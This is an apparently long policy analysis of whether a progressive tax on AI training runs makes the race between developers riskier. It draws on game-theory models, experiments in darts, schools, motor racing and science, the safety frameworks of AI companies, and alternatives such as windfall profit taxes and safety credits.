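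The leader can deploy the same version with a 13% chance of winning and only a 1% chance of disaster, so a laggard that waits will probably lose. The laggard's expected loss from waiting is about 0.88 at an enmity of 0.9, where it gambles, and about 0.52 at an enmity of 0.5, where it waits. The table gives the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster. The figures are original calculations, mostly using settings from one of the paper's charts.

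| Enmity | What the laggard does | Risk while it is behind | Risk if it catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Gambles | 41% | 7% |
| 0.5 | Waits | 7% | 7% |

Catching up makes the race much safer when enmity is high, because the former laggard can now compete with a version it understands. At moderate enmity, catching up makes almost no difference in this example.

In other cases, catching up is dangerous. Suppose enmity is 0.3, and the level-2 version has a 77% chance of winning and an 18% chance of disaster. A leader chooses to deploy the weaker version, which has a 5% chance of disaster, and the laggard waits. Once the laggard catches up, each fears that the other will deploy first, so both deploy the level-2 version. The overall risk rises from 9% to 19%.

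Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, whether a close race is safer depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a laggard's attempt ends the race. When this product is high, the race is safer if the states are level, and when it is moderate, the race is safer if one is behind. When it is very low, neither state deploys anything until the technology is safe. The result still holds if a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and a similar one holds with three competitors. In some three-way races, the safest arrangement is two leaders and one laggard.

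By the same reasoning, a small safety improvement can be worse than none if it persuades someone to deploy a technology that is still dangerous. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, suppose researchers make the laggard's version less dangerous, so that its chance of disaster falls from 11% to 7% and its chance of winning rises from 3% to 7%. The gamble is now just worth taking for the laggard, and the overall risk rises from 7% to 27%.

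### What this means for a tax

A tax on the leader doesn't give the laggard any knowledge. It may slow the leader down, but in the high-enmity example this hardly helps. The race has a 26% chance of ending in each period, while the laggard has only a 1% chance of catching up. If a tax halved the leader's chance of moving up a level, the risk would still be 41%. To make this race safer, a policy would have to help the laggard catch up quickly.

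Narrowing the gap only partway could make things worse. Stafford and colleagues point out that the risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that gambling is pointless, and that the laggard becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up. They suggest that outsiders could reduce the risk by helping a reckless laggard catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead. But they caution that this isn't general advice, and think that reducing enmity may work better than changing the gap.

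The result probably matters more for rival states than for rival companies. Few executives would consider losing to a competitor nine-tenths as bad as a catastrophe that also killed them. A government might see losing to a hostile power that way, but a national tax on AI training wouldn't apply to both sides of that race.

### Leaders that pause while laggards race

Laggards also race while the leader is cautious in a simpler model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Two states choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses and wins doesn't face this risk, but pausing makes it less likely to win.

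The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race. It expresses the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Cost of losing control | States are level | One state has a clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
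| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause, since the leader will probably win anyway. It makes the laggard less willing, since the laggard's best hope is to race while the leader is being careful. In the middle row, the laggard wins 38% of the time, so the overall risk of losing control is about 6%. If a tax removed the lead, the risk would be zero if each state trusted the other to pause, and 15% if they didn't.

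When the cost is 5, removing the lead can only do harm. The leader would have paused whatever its rival did, and the laggard would have followed. Once they are level, each will pause only if it expects the other to pause too.

### Trading technology for restraint

The leader could also offer the laggard something in return for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so its lead stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

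In one of their examples, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind:

- If it is one discovery behind, it has a good chance of overtaking the leader and prefers to race.
- If it is two behind, both sides prefer the deal.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader will probably win anyway and prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

A tax that cut the lead from three discoveries to two would make this deal possible, but one that cut it from two to one would rule it out. In practice, nobody could measure an AI developer's lead precisely enough to aim for the right size.

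The pattern also depends on the stakes. The deal works only if ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable and winning the race is very important. If losing were only a quarter as bad in the example, the leader would no longer be worried enough to share anything. If ordinary advances were worth little, a laggard far enough behind would give up without a deal, so a large gap would be enough to prevent a race.

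Paying the laggard to stay out can fail where sharing technology works. Under a cash deal, the laggard falls further behind until it is no longer a threat, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal. This objection is weaker if a government makes the payments out of tax revenue, because a law can commit it to keep paying.

The historical model for the deal is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading weapons technology, but many other countries objected to getting nothing in return. Some were close to being able to build a bomb, which gave them bargaining power. The final treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons access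 to civilian technology.

Stafford and Trager think this promise helped limit the number of nuclear powers to nine, but they acknowledge evidence that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. The problem is worse for AI, because the techniques that make a model useful to customers often also make it powerful.

### How developers can pace themselves

Developers may hold back without a deal if they can see what their rivals are doing and respond. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change their speed at any time, between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety research moves at a fixed speed *g*. The firms care only about profits, so any concern for the public would make restraint easier.

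In what the paper calls pacing, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it. Once the firms are tied, if they are exactly at the safe level, they advance at the speed of safety research. If they are above it, they pause until safety research catches up, unless they are so far above it that waiting isn't worthwhile, in which case they race.

The two cutoffs for the hazard reflect how much firms gain from speed. They are 0.5 and 1 when *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1. If both firms speed up from *g* to 1, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's progress cancels part of its own gain. If only one speeds up, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α. Below the lower cutoff, the firms race. Between the cutoffs, they may race or pace, although both would prefer that everyone paced. Above the upper cutoff, they may pace, and racing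 in all circumstances is no longer possible.

The hazard is an average for two firms that start at the safe level and race forever. Faster safety research makes pacing easier by lowering both cutoffs. At *g* = 0.8, for example, the cutoffs would be 0.2 and 0.4.

In the earlier example, the hazard is 0.9 and the lead is 0.1. Racing immediately is worth 0.3448 to the leader, while slowing down is worth 0.3396 if its rival keeps racing. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then slows down too, the leader gets 0.370, according to an original calculation from the paper's formulas.

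### When a shorter lead makes pausing easier

The same formulas show how the size of the lead affects the leader's choice, although the paper doesn't consider taxes. The table uses the same hazard and expresses each value as a multiple of the leader's current profits.

| Lead | Slow down, and the follower joins in | Slow down, but the follower keeps racing | Race immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
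| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 0.345 |
| 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.334 | 0.345 |

A leader that expects the follower to join in will slow down if its lead is less than about 0.29. With a longer lead, it would have to give up too much of its advantage before the follower joined it. A tax that cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 could therefore persuade the leader to stop racing. This is the opposite of what happens in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

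If the leader expects the follower to keep racing, the leader won't slow down at any lead in the table, so shortening the lead doesn't help. The same is true when the hazard is below the lower cutoff. In both cases, the tax could still make the race safer by slowing the leader directly, but not by bringing the firms closer together.

### When a tax removes the leader's room to pause

The tax does the most harm when the danger is high and the follower won't stop, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the danger. Suppose the hazard is 1.5, above the upper cutoff. The leader then prefers to slow down even if the follower will race past the safe level as soon as it catches up. A lead of 0.4 provides 0.8 units of safe time, and a lead of 0.1 provides 0.2. A tax that reduced the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 would therefore remove three-quarters of the safe time with no offsetting benefit.

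*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long such a pause could last in a race between two countries. If the follower is six months behind, it needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. The pause can last longer than the lead because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less left to copy as it catches up.

In a simplified version of the model, the catch-up time is

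ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ

where *G* is the capability gap, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. Halving the gap cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8, so the leader loses a third of its room to pause. Helping the follower can cost more. If a follower six months behind had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. A tax that only slows the leader is therefore less harmful in this respect than one whose revenue buys computing for laggards.

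The time is valuable if the leader uses it. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research. These figures depend on assumptions, including that the technology is very dangerous and that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. But they show how much a tax could raise the risk if it took away months that the leader would have used well.

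### Whether developers can see and trust each other

It therefore matters whether a follower that catches up will slow down, and whether the leader believes it will. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both firms race until a catastrophe.

Firms may need little trust in each other to stop. In one example, if each firm could see immediately that the other had stopped, a firm would be willing to stop first if it thought there was more than about a 5% chance that its rival would follow. The threshold is this low because the hazard is very high compared with the firms' impatience, so even a small chance of a safe future is worth the risk of stopping first.

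Slower detection makes it riskier for a firm to stop first, because its rival keeps racing until it finds out. But faster detection doesn't always help, because it also tempts each firm to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If both wait for proof, neither stops.

In AI, much of the uncertainty comes from models that companies use internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a delay of length *L* between developing a capability and revealing it by deployment. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. Between the cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. In an original calculation with a constant hazard and the same parameters as before, the longest delay that allows pacing is 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 when it is 0.6.

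If the constant hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing remains possible however long the delay. But racing is also possible whenever there is a delay, even at high hazards, because neither firm can see in time that the other has slowed down.

Independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten this delay by reporting on unreleased models. A tax might also help if the government published the size of each training run soon after the run started. In theoretical models where developers choose their precautions only once, such information can make close rivals more reckless. The information is more useful when developers can respond by slowing down.

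### Which assumptions decide the answer

The models also differ on whether a worse catastrophe makes developers more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the catastrophe is equally bad for a developer whether it waits or deploys, so its severity doesn't affect the decision, and a tax that changed the lead would not create any caution. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down reduces its own hazard, so a large enough danger does restrain it. This is more realistic for a developer that is clearly ahead than for one of several that are level, because any of the others could cause the catastrophe instead.

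The assumption in the table that best fits AI companies is that they can revise their choices. They regularly change their plans, as Anthropic did when it put off its next training run by at least six weeks. They can see each other's released models but not their internal ones, and it is unclear whether a rival that caught up would slow down. The case for a tax that narrows the lead is therefore strongest where companies have already credibly said that they will pause if the others do.

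| Assumption | A smaller lead makes the race safer if | A smaller lead makes it more dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes and bears the hazard | A laggard can cause a disaster for everyone by deploying too early | Only the winner's AI is dangerous, and the leader uses its lead for precautions |
| Whether progress is visible | Level developers can quickly see whether their rivals have slowed down | Developers can hide their progress, so none of them dares to slow down once they are level |
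| Enmity | It is high, and the laggard is capable enough to gamble | It is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to gamble until it gets closer |
| Whether developers can revise their choices | They can slow down together once they are level, and speed up again if someone cheats | They choose their precautions only once, or the follower will never slow down |

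## What experiments, sport, science and AI companies show

No government has imposed a progressive tax on AI training, so most evidence about its effects comes from other competitions. In darts and in school experiments, handicaps made contests closer without making the stronger side give up. Studies of racing drivers and scientists suggest that close competition leads people to take more risks or do worse work. But a compute tax would raise the stronger side's costs, while most of the handicaps changed the score, and none of the competitors could cause a disaster for everyone.

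### Head starts in darts

In professional darts, the player who throws first has a small advantage, because they never get fewer darts than their opponent and sometimes get more. Brox and Goller (2024) treated the first throw as a head start in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*. They studied 4,776 matches from 2010 to 2020 and compared those in which the weaker player threw first with those in which the stronger player did. They measured performance by a player's average score per three darts early in each game, when players are just trying to score as many points as possible.

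The favourite won about two-thirds of all the darts matches. When the underdog threw first, the favourite's chance of winning was about 7 percentage points lower. The underdog also scored 0.7 points more per three darts, where the average was about 98. The favourite scored 0.2 points less, which could easily be chance.

| Gap in ability | Favourite's chance of winning | Underdog's score | Favourite's score |
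|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −8.2 points | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Medium | −10.0 points | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Large | −4.5 points | +0.8 | −0.2 |

All three changes in the chance of winning are statistically significant, but the only significant changes in scores are the underdog's gains at medium and large gaps. This fits the discouragement effect, since a head start should encourage underdogs most when they would otherwise have little hope, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that the response grows with the gap.

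However, players compete for the first throw by throwing one dart each at the centre of the board, so an underdog who is playing well that day is more likely to get it. Brox and Goller adjust for both players' ability, ranking and experience, but not for form on the day, so some of the underdog's better scoring may be due to form rather than the head start.

The favourites in this study scored slightly more when the gap in ability was larger, whereas the theory predicts that they relax against weak opponents. Perhaps close matches put them under pressure, or they feared an embarrassing defeat by a weaker opponent. They scored less when a stronger opponent was waiting in the next round, which supports the assumption in models of long races that competitors consider what a win now will be worth later.

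### Bonuses in school tournaments

*The Incentive Effects of Affirmative Action in a Real-Effort Tournament* (Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel, 2009) reports an experiment with 337 pupils aged 10 to 13 at two private schools in Barcelona. One school taught sudoku puzzles in its maths classes and the other didn't. Each pupil competed against an anonymous pupil from the other school to solve more small sudokus in 30 minutes, and the winner of each pair got a €7 voucher.

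Some pupils competed without a bonus. In other groups, the inexperienced pupils got a fixed bonus of 8 or 20 solved puzzles, or a bonus proportional to the number they solved. The scores in the table exclude the bonuses, and the table covers only pupils who knew about the difference in experience. The last column counts all possible pairings within each group.

| Bonus for inexperienced pupils | Puzzles solved, experienced | Puzzles solved, inexperienced | Wins by inexperienced pupils |
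|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 22.9 | 24% |
| 8 puzzles | 37.8 | 22.6 | 32% |
| 20 puzzles | 35.7 | 27.0 | 72% |
| One for every two solved | 35.5 | 24.3 | 46% |
| One for every one solved | 37.5 | 22.1 | 58% |
| All bonus groups together | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52% |

The bonuses made the tournament almost perfectly even. The average pair solved about 4% more puzzles with a bonus, but pupils varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. After adjusting for ability, Calsamiglia and colleagues found the largest gains among the weaker experienced pupils and the stronger inexperienced ones. These were the pupils whose chances of winning the bonus was most likely to change. In the abstract of the published version, the researchers report that neither group performed significantly worse and that many participants performed better.

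The gain is small compared with the theoretical one in the earlier lottery example, where a score handicap that evened the race raised total effort by a third. But trying harder can only speed up a pupil's puzzle-solving to a limited extent, while an AI developer can buy more chips. The pupils also had little else to do for half an hour, so they gave up almost nothing by making an effort.

Helping competitors who are behind can also lead some of them to try less. Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, paid students according to how they ranked in a maths exam and tracked how much they studied on a website. Favouring the disadvantaged students led most of them to study more and do better in the exam, but the most able among them did worse, perhaps because they could now win without working as hard. A strong laggard might likewise ease off if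 the leader were taxed.

The stronger side sometimes eases off too. Brox and Goller cite an auction experiment by Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech in which favouring the weaker bidders encouraged them but made the stronger bidders less aggressive, which cancelled the benefit. They also cite a study by Jörg Franke that found that amateur golfers played better under handicap rules.

Of these experiments, the closest to a compute tax is Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt's from 1992, which gave some participants higher costs of effort and then compensated them. Calsamiglia and colleagues report that the compensation raised or lowered performance depending on its size and the size of the disadvantage. Companies may also respond to a handicap by not competing. California favours small firms in auctions for road contracts by treating their bids as 5% lower. According to research that Calsamiglia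 and colleagues cite, such preferences raise the cost of road building because they distort large, low-cost firms' decisions about whether to bid.

### Formula One's limits on research

Formula One teams use wind tunnels and computer simulations to improve their cars' aerodynamics, and the sport's governing body allows less of both to teams placed higher in the championship. This handicap on research is meant to make the competition more even, according to *The winners and losers from F1's aerodynamic testing reset*. The table applies the percentages in FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026) to the standard limits for each testing period, which usually lasts eight weeks.

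| Championship position | Share of the standard limit | Wind tunnel runs | New designs simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 224 | 1,400 |
| 2nd | 75% | 240 | 1,500 |
| 5th | 90% | 288 | 1,800 |
| 10th or lower, or a new team | 115% | 368 | 2,300 |

The same percentages apply to the computing that teams may use for simulations. A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from its later allowances. For example, a team that does 325 wind tunnel runs when its limit is 320 can do only 270 in the next period.

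Unlike a tax on training runs, this handicap always falls on the leader, even if the leader needs less research than its rivals. It also adjusts quickly. The limits depend on the previous season's results for the first half of the year and on the current standings for the second half. A team that does badly in the spring is therefore allowed more research in the autumn, which is especially valuable just before a major change in the rules for building cars.

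It is hard to tell how much the handicap has evened the championship. The top team's share has been 70% since 2022. Red Bull won the 2022 championship, so it started 2023 with the smallest allowance, and a penalty for overspending cut this by a further tenth. It still won 21 of the 22 races that year. McLaren overtook it in 2024 and won again in 2025, despite starting that year with the smallest allowance. A spending cap and new rules for building cars came in at about the same time as the research limits, so any of these could have helped McLaren catch up.

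Red Bull's and McLaren's repeated wins show that a leader can stay ahead with considerably less research than its rivals, because it keeps the knowledge behind its existing car. A leading AI developer would likewise keep its algorithms. The limits on research also differ little between close rivals, since the second-placed team is allowed only 7% more than the champion. A tax on training runs would have the same weakness if the two leading developers' runs were about the same size.

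### Crashes among closely ranked drivers

Car racing also offers evidence on risk, because crashes are visible and drivers can choose how aggressively to drive. *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) studied the top series of NASCAR, the American stock car championship, from 1990 to 2003. It estimated how a driver's chance of crashing depended on how many competitors were close behind or ahead in the rankings.

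Drivers crashed more often when lower-ranked competitors were close enough to displace them. Having higher-ranked competitors within reach mattered less. This supports the idea that losing a lead makes a leader less careful. It gives less support to the idea that a competitor who is behind takes more risks when they have a chance to catch up.

Bothner and colleagues also found that crowding from below mattered most when the rankings changed little from race to race. The lead in AI changes often, so the effect could be weaker there. A driver who expects the rankings to change again soon may have less reason to take big risks to defend one position.

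Piezunka, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied collisions between pairs of Formula One drivers in 732 races from 1970 to 2014. Drivers of similar age were especially likely to collide if they also had similar status. Such collisions were also more common when both drivers ranked highly and the season was nearly over, according to a summary by the management scholar Henrich Greve. So close rivals may take the greatest risks when the prize is large and little time is left to win it.

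Drivers of similar ability also spend more time near each other on the track, which could cause some collisions without any extra recklessness. This closeness is a less convincing explanation for the NASCAR result, because it wouldn't obviously make rivals behind a driver matter more than rivals ahead. In both sports, a driver who crashes usually loses the race and might get hurt, whereas an AI developer that took a similar risk would impose most of the danger on other people.

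### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a situation closer to AI development by asking pairs of people recruited online to play rival technology companies. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and usually paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

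A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, while the loser faced no such risk. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The rules strongly reward a tiny advantage. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60%. If both players always choose Safe, each earns 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player earns 110.4 points with a 6.7% risk of a setback, for an expected 103, and the other earns 8.6. These figures are this report's own calculations, but they help explain why participants chose Unsafe more than half the time even when the maximum risk was 90%.

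Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices in the race. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

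They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. These findings are exploratory, so they are more likely to be flukes than a confirmed prediction would be. The most reliable predictor was the rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this result is much weaker. In that case, each additional step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by 21% or 26%, depending on whether the analysis adjusted for the player's first move. Only the 26% estimate is statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 for the other). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that being ahead made them slightly more likely to choose it again.

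Even if the effect of position is real, it doesn't show that a close race is more dangerous. One player's lead is the other's deficit, and the analysis assumes that each step matters equally to both. Closing the gap would therefore make the laggard more careful and the leader less careful by about the same amount. The overall danger would depend on which of them could do more harm, and we can't learn that from the experiment because each player's risk was private. In an AI race where one company's mistake could harm everyone, a developer might worry about its rival's choices as well as its own.

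Players' responses to a rival's last move may be more relevant to a tax. If a tax slowed a careful leader enough for a reckless laggard to set the pace, the laggard's behaviour could spread. But players who saw a rival choose Safe were more likely to choose Safe themselves, so careful behaviour could spread too. Developers would have to respond to each other's caution in this way for a close race to allow both to slow down.

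### Rushed research in structural biology

Scientists race too, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive. The archive rates each structure on objective measures of quality, which few other fields have.

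A researcher who keeps working on a structure can make it more accurate, but runs a greater risk that another team will publish first. In Hill and Stein's model, the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors. These projects should therefore be the most rushed and have the lowest quality, and Hill and Stein found this in the archive. They estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, counting from the archive's start in 1971.

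Important proteins might be harder to study, which would also lower the quality of the work. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, these scientists belonged to large collaborations called structural genomics consortia. The quality of their work fell less as a protein's potential rose, which difficulty alone would not explain, so competition for credit probably causes much of the problem.

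This is good evidence that the prospect of being beaten can reduce the quality of technical work. It resembles AI development more than a car race does, because the researchers chose how long to keep improving their work. But Hill and Stein studied how many teams a project attracts, not how far apart those teams are. Their result therefore supports the worry that a tax would shorten the lead less than it supports the worry that a tax could draw in more developers. Scientists can also correct a poor protein structure later, whereas a developer might take more care to avoid a mistake it couldn't undo.

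### What AI companies' safety policies say about rivals

AI companies' safety rules can depend on what their rivals do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

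The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to a danger that already existed. The company would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

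Both clauses depend on the rival's behaviour, not the length of the lead. But a tax could make them more likely to apply. If it let a careless laggard overtake a careful leader, the laggard might release a dangerous system first, and the former leader's policy would then allow it to be less careful. A tax that slowed a careless leader would make the clauses less likely to apply.

In the version of the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic commits to delaying development if it believes that it is clearly ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This replaces an earlier promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The new commitment is close to an assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that only a leader can be careful and still win. If a tax removed Anthropic's lead, the commitment to delay would no longer apply.

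These policies are more direct evidence than studies of darts or car racing because they show how the companies expect to respond to competition. But they are only statements of intent. The companies revise them often and decide for themselves whether the conditions apply. A company might ignore such a clause under pressure, or be more careful than it requires.

### Testing times and Anthropic's delay

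There is a little evidence about what AI companies do. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model for dangers, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. GPT-4 held its lead for much longer than o3's predecessor, o1, so OpenAI apparently tested for longer when it was further ahead, as the theory predicts. But by 2025 OpenAI was also releasing models more often and had automated more of its tests, so the shorter testing time doesn't necessarily mean it became less careful because its lead had shrunk.

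Anthropic's pre-training delay of at least six weeks, announced in November 2026, also fits the theory, because the company was ahead by its own measure. But it was only narrowly ahead, so the decision shows that a company can delay without a long lead. Anthropic may have hoped to set an example for other companies, or to attract staff. One decision isn't enough to tell these motives apart, or to know what Anthropic would have done if it had been behind.

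The delay may matter less than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. This estimate comes from a model, but it is plausible because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors aren't waiting.

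If Anthropic's own progress slows as little as the estimate suggests, caution shortens its lead less than in most race models, where the leader loses a week of its lead for each week of safety work. Anthropic might get six weeks of extra security and alignment work on its next model and lose only a few days. Even a short lead would then leave room for a lot of safety work, and losing part of that lead to a tax would do less harm.

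By the same reasoning, a tax may shorten the lead by less than in the earlier example. That example, in which the tax set the leader back about six weeks, assumed that capability depends on the size of the largest run. If most progress comes from research that continues whatever happens to the largest run, the delay could be much smaller. However, a tax would apply to every large run, so the delays could add up over several generations of models.

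## Tax designs that do not shrink the lead

Four other policies might serve some of the fairness goals of a progressive training tax without making the race more dangerous: a progressive tax on profits, a training tax with credits for safety work, a rule requiring developers to share their findings, and a common limit on the speed of research. Only the first two are taxes, but a government could combine the others with a tax.

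Besides the lead, a policy can change a developer's gain from speed, which is what the developer gets by finishing a little earlier or skipping some safety work. The four policies also differ in how much they limit concentrated power and how much money they raise.

### Taxing the winner's profits

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Bova and colleagues add the clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. A compulsory tax would work similarly.

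Suppose the winner gives up a share *t* of its profits. Let *d* measure how developers feel about where the money goes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If there is no disaster, the payoffs are:

- Winner: 1 − *td*
- Loser: (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *d*)

With *t* = 0.5, *d* = 0.2 and an enmity *e* of 0.8, the winner gets 0.9 and the loser gets 0.5. Losing is 44% worse than winning instead of 80%, so developers behave as if enmity were 0.44. In general, the effective enmity is *e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*). The table applies this formula to the earlier example with a lead of 0.4.

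| Share of profits given up | Effective enmity | Winner's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 56% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The race becomes much safer even though the lead is the same in every row. Even the leader gains, because a disaster would have destroyed its profits anyway. The leader would prefer a rate of about 56%, the lowest that makes total safety possible, while the laggard would prefer 100%. If a training tax halved the lead, a 56% tax of this kind would compensate, keeping safety at 0.5.

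Bova and colleagues also consider companies that join before they know who is ahead. In their main example, with two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the average risk of disaster is 23% without a clause. If the winner gives away everything, the risk is zero, and both companies expect to be better off as long as *d* is below about 0.4. They find that companies gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous.

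These results depend on developers seeing some value in what the tax funds. If they consider that spending as bad as a disaster (*d* = 1), the formula gives an enmity of 0.8 at any tax rate. This is partly because the model assumes the tax also reduces the loser's benefit from a rival's safe victory. If that benefit comes from being alive, even a 50% tax whose revenue is wasted lowers enmity to 0.6.

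### Why progressive rates matter for a profit tax

In Gan's model, a flat profit tax does not slow the race. Suppose three labs, each with other business worth 1, compete for a prize worth 3. A flat tax of one-third takes the same fraction from the winner and the losers, so finishing a month earlier raises a lab's payoff by the same percentage as it would without the tax.

Now suppose the government exempts the first 1 of each lab's profits and takes two-thirds of the rest. The winner pays 2 and the losers pay nothing, so the government raises the same total as before. But the prize is now worth only 1 after tax. According to Gan's results for a prize of that size, the labs would cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If the government took the whole prize, the probability would fall to 12%. Apart from fairness,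 this is a good reason to make a profit tax progressive.

Such a tax might also reduce total effort. In the earlier contests for a prize of 120, a 50% tax on the prize, regardless of who wins, would halve both developers' efforts and leave their odds unchanged. But if they could deduct all their training costs at the same rate, even if they lost, the tax would halve their costs too, and their efforts wouldn't change. A progressive tax could also make the race closer if the leader had more to gain from winning, since the leader would then face a higher rate.

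### Collecting the tax after someone has won

A company that won the race might be powerful enough to refuse to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner could break its promise and might even be able to disrupt legal proceedings. If developers thought there was a 50% chance that the winner would pay the 56% tax, the leader's safety in the example would be 0.65 instead of 1. A tax paid in shares, like the one in Sanders's bill, would give the government its stake before the race ended, although a sufficiently powerful company could ignore its shareholders too.

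Ordinary tax avoidance is a more familiar problem. The Windfall Trust cites estimates that companies shift around 40% of global corporate profits offshore, costing governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year. The current 15% global minimum tax was expected to raise $155 billion to $190 billion a year. The Trust guesses that a 25% minimum would raise at least $400 billion more, but that would require far more international cooperation than there is now.

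Investors would object that a profit tax reduces their reward for risking billions on AI. Economists who prefer to tax personal income would object to taxing profits twice, once in the company and again when shareholders receive them. Some supporters of taxing AI would be disappointed because the tax raises nothing from a developer that is still losing money. It also does not stop a dominant developer from controlling the most capable systems.

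### Credits for safety work

Another option is to keep the progressive training tax but give developers a tax credit for safety work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the tax cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.3 and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The credit could offset this drop by compensating developers for part of the time and money that precautions take.

If both developers receive a credit that covers a share *k* of the cost of precautions, the leader's safety becomes

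lead after tax / [*e* × (1 − *k*)]

Restoring safety to 0.5 requires *k* = 25%, the same percentage by which the tax shortened the lead. In the earlier example where the tax cut the lead from 8.2 months to 6.8, the credit would have to cover about 17% of the cost. If the tax made the developers exactly level, the credit would have to cover the entire cost.

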